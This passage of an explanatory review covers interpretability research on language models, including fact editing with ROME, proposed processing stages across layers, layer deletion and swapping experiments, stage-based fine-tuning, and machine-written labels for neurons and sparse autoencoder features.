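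Editing tests whether a change to one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose, as a simplified example, that three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the score for "Seattle" and nothing to the score for "Paris". Tracing would identify the middle layer. But if an edit makes the first layer add 10 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", by 10 to 6. The edit succeeds even though the weights that favour "Seattle" haven't changed.

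Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model carries factual information, and they credit it with revealing that the subject's last token is important, which is also where ROME works best. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, there is little reason to expect tracing results to predict where in that range edits work best. The conjecture would fit the broad label "middle layers" but not the idea that each fact has its own layer. It also doesn't explain why edits work outside the middle layers. Meng and colleagues base it partly on evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference, but Hase and colleagues cite evidence that it can do great damage.

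In their survey, Barez and colleagues consider localisation a useful starting point, but point out that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, because transformers can represent the same information in many places.

### Facts or word patterns

Another objection is that the MLPs may not store anything that deserves the name "knowledge". In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Dai and colleagues' method to search BERT for units that handle grammar. They found one unit for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Both were in the same top layers as the units for facts, and the method localised grammar about as narrowly as it did facts. This counts against the specificity claim, since a method that finds "knowledge neurons" for grammar hasn't found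 a separate store of facts.

Switching off the plural unit lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", as expected. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. The unit therefore seems to reflect which words occur together more than it reflects a rule of grammar. Editing the units that the search found also had a limited effect, changing BERT's choice between a correct and an incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases.

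ROME changes answers much more reliably, but its edits are narrow. After Niu and colleagues changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. When they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

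The examples show that ROME does not give the model a consistent new belief, but they are weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact. ROME writes a single association from one subject to one answer, while training may have stored the fact many times, in both directions and in different words. Meng and colleagues had already noted that reversing a statement requires a separate edit.

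Edits can also be too broad. ROME lowered the score for similar subjects by 2.7 percentage points in the GPT-2 XL test and by 4.1 points in GPT-J. Volunteers also rated text from the model edited with ROME as somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited with constrained fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues measured a similar spillover when they erased whole relations from BERT by zeroing the output weights of 20 units. Erasing places of birth roughly doubled BERT's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) on that relation but raised it by only 1% on others. Erasing places of work raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and 10% on others.

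Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that the value of tracing has been exaggerated, but reject their suggestion that understanding a model better may not help people change it. They think the problem is that ROME edits only MLPs, even though Meng and colleagues found in their own tracing that attention also plays a role in recall.

### Recall in newer models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the layer at which the model could stop processing the name. They copied the name's activations at one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered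 "German". On average, this worked from layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, counting from 0. These layers are early in both models, so "middle layers" does not accurately describe every GPT-style model.

They then looked for the smallest set of layers the model needed to recall the fact. They passed the name's activations through only a few layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. On average, a fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. The paths were non-contiguous, meaning they skipped at least one layer, for 79% of facts in Qwen and 33% in Llama.

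For about 80% of the facts in both models, Hochman and colleagues also found an alternative set of layers that could produce the answer. These backup paths ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Their depth depended on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the name's own earlier activations, Llama's backup paths ended at layer 17.7 on average. It is unclear whether the models use these paths in normal runs.

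This could explain Hase and colleagues' result. If recall takes several steps, an edit at any necessary step can change the answer, wherever the model stores the fact. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". But their method tests whole layers, including attention, and some of the necessary layers may be combining the parts of a name or preparing the vector for a later step rather than storing the fact. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses several layers to recall a fact than that it stores the fact across them.

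Later tokens often need information from the subject's earlier activations, so attention does not always simply copy a finished result from the subject's last token. When Hochman and colleagues kept a name's final activations in the later layers but replaced all its earlier ones with those of another person, the answer was wrong for 45% of facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen.

A model may also recall a fact but not use it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines 31 models on prompts that contradict a memorised fact, for instance by giving a country the wrong capital. The logit lens revealed the choice between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt mainly in late layers, though it may have missed an earlier choice. Rewording the question changed the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

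## Large language models: stages of processing by depth

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that a language model's layers form four stages, each with its own job. They call the stages universal because they found similar patterns in three families of models: GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi, and Pythia, a set of open models for research.

| Stage | Proposed job | Signs |
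|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words into whole words and names | Deleting or moving the first layer ruins the output, and attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text from its context | Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens finds little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | MLPs contribute more, and units that promote particular tokens appear |
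| Residual sharpening | Clear away features and candidates that are no longer useful | Units that suppress tokens outnumber units that promote them |

The first name refers to how models receive text. A word such as "Libertarian" may arrive as two tokens, "Liber" and "tarian", which the model has to combine before it can treat them as one word.

To find the units behind the last two stages, Lad and colleagues used each MLP unit's output weights to calculate its effect on every token's score, much as Geva and colleagues had done. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers the scores of a few. In 11 models, prediction neurons appeared around the middle, were most common at about 85% of the depth, and gave way to suppression neurons in the last layers.

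The names of these two stages go a little beyond the evidence. "Ensembling" implies that many units each contribute a prediction of the next token. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing", and groups of units predicted it better than any single unit, but a group would usually do better even if its units had different functions. "Sharpening" implies that the prediction becomes more certain, but in some Pythia models it became less certain in the final layers. Suppression neurons may therefore also reduce the model's confidence when it is too high.

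Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. They also note that the stages describe averages over many tokens, so a particular kind of token, such as a name in a factual question, may be processed differently.

### Deleting and swapping layers

The idea of stages grew out of two experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers. If h is the residual stream that enters a layer and g(h) is everything the layer adds, the stream leaves as h + g(h). Deleting the layer removes g(h) and passes h on unchanged. Swapping two neighbouring layers runs the second one first:

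normal order: h + g1(h) + g2(h + g1(h))

swapped order: h + g2(h) + g1(h + g2(h))

If neither layer's addition affects what the other computes, both lines reduce to h + g1(h) + g2(h). A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers depend little on each other, though they may compute different things.

Lad and colleagues tried deleting and swapping layers throughout each model, without retraining, and tested the effects on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their original predictions, and those with more layers kept more, partly because one layer is a twelfth of the smallest GPT-2 model but only a forty-eighth of the largest. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions.

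Changes to the first layer ruined the models' predictions, which spread thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, while GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same. GPT-2 was also more robust in general, perhaps because its developers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

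The damage from removing the first layer is weak evidence that the layer performs detokenization. Without it, later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training, so the output would probably collapse whether or not the first layer assembled words. Lad and colleagues themselves regard this layer as an extension of the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token and can't combine it with earlier ones.

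### Assembling words from pieces

More direct evidence for detokenization comes from the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, which Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied without running the model at all. The vector that enters this layer is a token vector e plus a position vector p. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score that a head at position i gives to position j therefore splits into six parts:

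score = e_i·M·e_j + p_i·M·p_j + e_i·M·p_j + p_i·M·e_j + c·e_j + c·p_j

Here M combines the head's query and key weights, and c comes from the query bias. The first part depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for any pair in the vocabulary. For the current token "tarian", the highest-scoring token in one head was "Liber". For "iens", it was "sap" in two heads, as in "sapiens". The parts that depend only on position were higher for nearby tokens. Together, these scores direct attention to tokens that are both close and related, as detokenization requires.

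The label fits some heads much better than others. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token scores identified tokens that form a pair with the current one. The average AUC was 0.88 for the best head and 0.29 for the worst, where chance is 0.5. The best head also linked "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it helps assemble names as well as words.

Reading the weights works here because the possible inputs are known, as they are in Hinton's family-tree network and in the first layer of an image network. But attention scores show only which tokens a head draws on, not whether the layer combines them into a word.

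Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested that step in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They split words that the model normally receives as one token and, near the end of the network, compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. "Po" + "or" reached a similarity of 0.91 to "poor", while "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 to "error". Similarity also predicted whether the model's top choice for the next token would match its choice after the intact word. The two matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

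Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching on thousands of pairs in which one split had worked and the other had failed. Some pairs shared their last piece, like "po-or" and "err-or". Copying the output of attention in layer 1 (the second block, since they count from 0) from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap on average, so the model partly reconstructed "poor" from "err-or". Patching any component before layer 1 had no effect. Other pairs shared their first piece, like "fo-lder" and "fo-od". In these pairs, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

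Layer 1 also carries information between ordinary neighbouring words, but its effect on split words is about eight times as large. The attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. GPT-2 is in the second group, so its first layer probably starts the process without finishing it. Words split into more pieces also needed more layers. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6.

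"Detokenization" is the best supported of the four names, because the patching experiments test both whether a representation of the whole word is present and whether the model uses it. The main gap in the evidence is that Busigin and Pinter's method only works for words that also exist as a single token. This excludes rare words and most proper names, which are the words a model most needs to assemble from pieces.

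### A ladder, a path or an average

"Feature engineering" is a much vaguer name, and it covers a large share of the network. It suggests that each layer builds on the last, as in the edge-part-object account of image networks. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared this idea with two alternatives.

| Regime | What each layer does | Expected pattern across layers | Expected error due to limited depth, for ℓ layers |
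|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Builds more abstract features from simpler ones | Simple inputs stop changing early, and deeper models add new levels on top | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Takes one step along a smooth path | Updates are small, and neighbouring ones point in similar directions | About 1/ℓ³ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Approximates the whole change, with its own error | Updates are small and even, and neighbouring ones are nearly unrelated | About 1/ℓ |

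The last column follows from how errors add up. In ensemble averaging, each of the ℓ layers contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number:

total error ≈ √ℓ · (1/ℓ) = 1/√ℓ

The loss grows with the square of the error near the best possible output, so an error of 1/√ℓ gives a loss of 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each step's error is only about 1/ℓ², so the total error is √ℓ/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5 and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

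Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers between them turned it much less. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made updates of roughly equal size. The other 0.4% hardly changed in these layers, and were mostly the first tokens of documents rather than simple words that the model had finished processing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller turn, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This is more consistent with deeper models dividing the same work into smaller steps than with their adding new levels of abstraction.

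These results count against compositional assembly but not against a smooth path. To separate the two remaining regimes, Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring updates and found that their directions had little to do with each other. They also fitted a formula to about 200 published results for Chinchilla, a family of language models that differ in width m, depth ℓ and amount of training data D:

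L = c_m/m^α + c_ℓ/ℓ^β + c_D/D^γ + L₀

The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value of 1 expected from ensemble averaging and far from the 3 expected from a fully trained smooth path. Experiments with small artificial networks supported this interpretation. Networks that learned to imitate a smooth process reached an exponent near 3 after enough training, while those that imitated an irregular process stayed near 1.

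The exponent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks that imitated a smooth process also had an exponent near 1 early in training. Liu and colleagues therefore have to assume that language models train for long enough to leave that phase. The angles measure how far a layer turns a vector, not what information it adds, so two layers could turn a vector by the same amount while doing quite different things.

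Liu and colleagues accept a weaker kind of specialisation, in which groups of layers have different functions and the layers within each group average out one another's errors. When they repeated causal tracing on the Space Needle prompt in Pythia-12b, they found two such groups, an earlier one that seemed to gather information about the building and a later one that seemed to extract the city. Four stages could exist in this form if they are broad groups of layers rather than a strict sequence of steps. The large turns in the first and last layers, which are similar in models of different depths, also fit the idea that the layers at each end have a distinct function.

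### Guessing and refining

Another account is that early layers guess the next token and later layers refine the guess. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked each layer's top prediction with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a trained linear correction to each layer's vector. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English text made up over 75% of top predictions at the first layer and about a third at the last. The model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions by the last layer.

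The "guess" may come from the lens rather than the model. Training fits the lens to the model's final predictions, and if a vector contains little information about the next token, the safest prediction is a common word. Gupta and colleagues cut the most frequent token's share in training the lens by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the predictions from early layers. A simple training bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But this doesn't show that later layers use a "guess", and the early results would look much the same if the first layers were only assembling words.

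Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence from multiple-choice questions, because they also used activation patching. The lens suggested that Pythia-6.9B first moves the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of its ranking and chooses among them later. They then copied activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied into the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied into the later layers. The change happened at about the depth the lens had indicated. This is good evidence for two phases in this kind of task, although ordinary text has no short list of permitted answers.

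In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B using mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half noticeably changed what later layers computed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers or later tokens, but it harmed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping a layer in the first half did. The second half therefore seems to make many separate adjustments to the current prediction. "Refinement" describes this well, and the evidence doesn't depend on a lens.

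The same experiments suggest two distinct halves more than four stages. The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. Through much of the first half, layers tended to cancel part of what was already in the residual stream, and in the second half they tended to strengthen it. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction ensembling at about the same point.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether difficult material uses more depth. Gupta and colleagues used a lens, which shows when the final answer first becomes readable. In two models with 32 layers, they found that words such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers to see which ones the computation depends on, and found no shift towards later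 layers for questions that needed more steps of reasoning or for harder mathematics problems. Even when "the" is at the top of a model's ranking by layer 5, the model's output can still depend on all the layers after it. Liu and colleagues' even updates fit this explanation.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that deeper models take smaller steps. It would also be expected if stages occupied fixed fractions of the depth, so it doesn't distinguish between averaging and stages.

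### Whether the middle has its own job

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence for a distinct middle stage. Zhang, Shen and colleagues gave a model short sequences that followed the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both have the pattern ABBA. A probe trained to name the pattern with one set of words worked best on the other set in the middle layers, where probes also identified the words themselves less accurately. This supports the claim that the middle layers contain information about abstract patterns, which Liu and colleagues' angles could not have detected.

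Zhang and colleagues also scored attention heads by how much information pairs of heads carried jointly and how much they merely shared. In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the most joint information were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, accuracy on reasoning tasks fell most when the researchers progressively removed the heads with the most joint information, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the heads with the most shared information. The scores are crude because they use only the overall size of each head's output at each step and ignore its direction. Adding MLPs to the analysis also changed how the scores varied with depth, so the exact location of the stage depends on the method.

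This may still be consistent with the robustness of the middle layers to deletion, because Lad and colleagues removed one layer at a time and tested ordinary text, while Zhang and colleagues removed many heads and tested reasoning. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier experiments with skipped and swapped layers all found mathematics to be an exception to this robustness. Skipping a middle layer may do little harm to most next-word predictions and still break a calculation.

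Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured directly how much layers depend on one another. For two layers, they calculate how much the first layer's addition changes what the second one adds:

U = g2(h + g1(h)) − g2(h)

If the second layer would have added the same thing anyway, U is zero. For three or more layers, they run every possible subset and subtract whatever the smaller subsets explain, so that only the part that needs all the layers remains. With F for the stream after the listed layers have run, the formula for three layers is

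U = F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − h

Kim and Lim divided the size of U by the size of the last layer's actual addition and tracked this ratio through training. In Pythia-410m, it rose from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. It rose in all seven models they tested and for every group size from two to six. The parts can partly cancel and the ratio can exceed 1, so a ratio of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of the last layer's work depends on the whole group.

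They then subtracted U from the stream and, for comparison, subtracted a random vector of the same length. Removing U did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but the margin varied widely. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing U multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2.0. In Amber-7B, the figures were 1.8 and 1.05. A random vector is a lenient control, since most directions in a large activation space matter little. But layers that only made independent corrections would have no U to remove, so the simplest version of the averaging account can't be right for the whole network.

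The results are easier to reconcile if the dependence between layers varies with depth. In Pythia-410m, Kim and Lim found the strongest joint computation in a band of early layers just after the first ones. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama consists largely of separate adjustments. Models may therefore build features step by step in part of the first half and rely on averaging in much of the second. Kim and Lim tested only groups of neighbouring layers, so dependence between distant layers could change this interpretation.

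### Why a removable layer may still have a job

If several layers contribute to the same result, deleting them one at a time can make each look unnecessary. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the right token's score, and the best wrong token scores 3. Deleting any one layer leaves the right token with a score of 4, so the model still answers correctly. Deleting any two leaves it with a score of 2, and the answer becomes wrong.

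Busigin and Pinter measured an effect of this kind in words split into five pieces, where the middle pieces help pass information from the first piece to the last. Corrupting all the middle pieces together lowered the similarity to the intact word by up to 21%. That was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from corrupting them one at a time, because when only one piece was corrupted, the others partly compensated for it.

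Removing several layers at once also makes a model look less robust than removing single layers does. Lad and colleagues had found Pythia-6.9B robust to losing individual layers in the middle. When Kim and Lim removed four neighbouring layers from the same model, perplexity rose from 19.3 to 38.8 for layers 26 to 29, and to over 8,000 for layers 3 to 6. Even removing the later block doubled perplexity, so those layers are not really redundant.

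Kim and Lim also warn against treating similarity or independence as proof that a layer is dispensable. A layer may leave the overall arrangement of vectors almost unchanged and still add something the output depends on, or it may add a lot without depending on its neighbours. In Amber-7B, removing the pair of layers with the most similar activations gave a worse perplexity (55.7) than removing the pair with the least similar activations (26.9).

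Ablation can also overstate a layer's importance. A model may fail after losing a layer because the later layers can't process the unfamiliar input they then receive, which is probably what happens when the first layer is removed.

### Fine-tuning by stage

If stage labels are accurate, developers might be able to use them to choose which layers to train for a new task. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) presents LIFT, a method based on this idea. The paper defines its own three stages: "conceptualization" near the input, "reasoning" in the middle, and "textualization" near the output. It also divides the reasoning layers into active and idle ones, where an idle layer barely changes the direction of the vector it receives.

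To find where conceptualization ends, they give the model the same question in two languages and measure how similar its activations are at each layer. They place the boundary where the growth of this similarity first slows, which for Llama-3-8B is after the first two layers. But in their English-Chinese example, similarity rose from 0.745 at layer 2 to 0.851 at layer 12, so another reasonable rule could have put the boundary much later.

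LIFT then tests which stage limits performance on the task. It stores one stage's weights at low precision and measures the loss of accuracy, then keeps only that stage at high precision and measures accuracy again. Finally, it trains only the layers of the stage that seems to matter most. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on ProofWriter (logic problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Shao and colleagues gave AdaLoRA, which spreads its changes over all the layers, the same number of trainable weights as LIFT.

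| Trained layers | Number of layers (ProofWriter / GSM8K) | ProofWriter | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| Conceptualization | 2 / 2 | 37.3% | 74.0% (chosen by LIFT) |
| Active reasoning | 18 / 20 | 57.7% (chosen by LIFT) | 67.9% |
| Idle reasoning | 10 / 8 | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Textualization | 2 / 2 | 46.4% | 56.5% |
| All, ordinary method | 32 / 32 | 56.1% | 67.8% |
| All, AdaLoRA | 32 / 32 | 47.8% | 72.4% |

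On these tasks, LIFT chose the best block and beat training every layer, sometimes only slightly. It also took about 11% less time than full training on average across all the experiments. But Qwen2-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 78.9% before any training to 75.8% after LIFT.

The ProofWriter result is weak evidence for the label "reasoning", because the winning block has nine times as many layers as the blocks at either end, and therefore more trainable weights. The diagnostic test has the same problem, since lowering the precision of 18 layers disturbs more of the model than lowering the precision of two. Even so, the differences between stages were often within the margins of error. For Llama on GSM8K, lowering precision did the most harm in the active reasoning layers, but keeping precision high helped most in the conceptualization layers. LIFT chose the conceptualization layers because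 their combined score was 3.1 points against 2.0, but the underlying figures had margins of error of around two points.

Location clearly mattered on GSM8K, where training two early layers beat training twenty middle ones and training two late layers did far worse. Block size can't explain that result. But AdaLoRA came within two points of LIFT with changes spread over the whole network, so much of the gain over ordinary training may come from changing fewer weights. And if early layers are the best place to train, "conceptualization" is only one possible reason. Changing them also affects the input to all thirty later layers, and Busigin and Pinter found that the related Llama 2 model starts to assemble words from their pieces in the same early layers.

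LIFT's success is therefore evidence that changes work better in some layers than in others, but it doesn't confirm the names of the stages. Hase and colleagues also found a mismatch between the layers where editing a fact works and the layers where causal tracing locates it. A fairer test would train blocks of equal size, some within a single proposed stage and others shifted a few layers up or down so that they cross a boundary. If the stages are real divisions, the blocks within one stage should do better.

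## Names for neurons, features and whole activations, written by machine

Each layer of a large language model contains many thousands of hidden units, too many for people to inspect and name by hand. Researchers therefore have other language models write the descriptions, which can describe a single unit, a feature (a direction in activation space) or a whole activation vector. The descriptions are fluent whether or not they are accurate, so the main difficulty is checking them.

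### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units are hard to name because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. "Cat detector" and "car detector" are both wrong, and "cat or car detector" doesn't explain why one unit responds to both.

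The usual explanation is superposition. If a network needs more features than it has units, it can give each feature a direction of its own, instead of a unit, and let the directions overlap. Suppose that a layer has two units and has to represent cats, cars and grass. It can space the three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (0.87, 0.5)

car = (−0.87, 0.5)

grass = (0, −1)

Later layers can read a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the two products.

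| What is in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the others are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. Two units can therefore keep three features apart. But if a cat and a car appear together, both readings fall to 0.5, and if grass appears too, the activations cancel to zero. The arrangement works only if few features are present at once.

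Unit 2 activates equally for a cat and a car, so it is polysemantic. Unlike the units, the directions in this layer have accurate names.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Tiwari and colleagues used to split a truth probe into features, are an attempt to find such directions. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

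f = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with length fixed at 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder has to represent each vector with few features. In the two-unit layer, it could represent a cat as (1, 0, 0) and reconstruct the activations exactly.

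This training does not require the features to be readable, as Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), so someone has to name them afterwards.

The penalty can even favour features that don't quite fit a simple name. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S, another stands for the word "short", and their directions are at right angles. For "short", both features should have an activation of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the direction for "short" tilts halfway towards the other, a single activation of √2 rebuilds the same vector, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The feature for words beginning with S then stays off for "short", and this exception to its name can't be found by looking only at its strongest examples.

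Researchers call this absorption. Barez and colleagues list it among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that duplicate one another, split into several narrower ones, change when training starts from different random weights, or never activate. Features that change with the starting weights are the biggest problem for functional labels, because they may not be part of the original network at all.

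### Labels written by a language model

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming of units in 2023, using GPT-4 to label units in GPT-2. Others later applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and find the passages where the unit is most active.
2. Show a language model these passages, with the activation at each token, and ask it for a short label.
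3. Give a language model only the label and have it predict the unit's activation at each token of other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations, usually by their correlation.

The score measures how well the label predicts the unit's activity on the chosen passages. Šekrst and Geld repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers that this test can't distinguish what a unit responds to from something that merely accompanies it. A label can therefore score well and then fail to predict the unit's activity on different text.

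In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated the same BERT units. Within one dataset, a unit's top sentences often shared an obvious pattern, but in another dataset the pattern could be completely different. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of English sentences, so its top sentences show only part of what activates the unit. A person or language model labeling the unit from one dataset would have no reason to doubt the label.

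Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each label as a claim that the unit activates on all texts that fit the label and on no others. The passages that activate a unit most strongly are a poor test of this claim because they include no texts that fit the label but leave the unit off. They also intervened on units to check whether the model's handling of the named concept changed. Even the labels that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the units they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the named concepts.

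The weak causal effects are evidence against the claim that the network uses single units for the concept. A group of units could still carry it, since deleting a language model's layers one at a time can also make each layer look unnecessary.

Labels for features have sometimes passed a causal test. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to the capital of California. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the model itself produced the changed answer.

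The scores also need to be compared with those from an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features looked about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and their automatic labels scored about as well. Hewitt and Liang's probe for parts of speech likewise did almost as well on an untrained network. The activations of a random network still depend on the words in its input, so a feature that activates on a particular word can have an accurate label whether or not the network was trained. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that a label describes something learned in training.

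### Whether single units are hard to name after all

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to establish the study of single units, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic units in InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous unit that responds to both cat faces and cars is responding to a V shape they share. He blames flaws in the network's design for most of the confusion in its late layers. In a network with newer design improvements but the same size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret.

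The V shape is a better kind of label than "cats and cars" because it predicts that other things with the same shape should activate the unit too. That prediction needs testing before anyone relies on the label, since a labeller looking for a common element can often find one. *Media Monitor* quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who also worked on the 2023 test of GPT-4's labels, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

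Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire published more detailed evidence a month later. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the MLP units of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the unit activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents investigate individual units and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

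- Detection. A model that had only the description predicted whether a unit would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, where the alternative was random text.
- Simulation. They replaced a unit's strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the unit, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- Writing. Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

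The simulation result is the most convincing because it tests a description by its effect on the model. The 95% figure is less convincing because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a given unit, so a vague description could pass the test. Labels for experts did much worse when Lasy and colleagues tested them on ordinary passages instead of selected ones. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues consider the ones that matter most in the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

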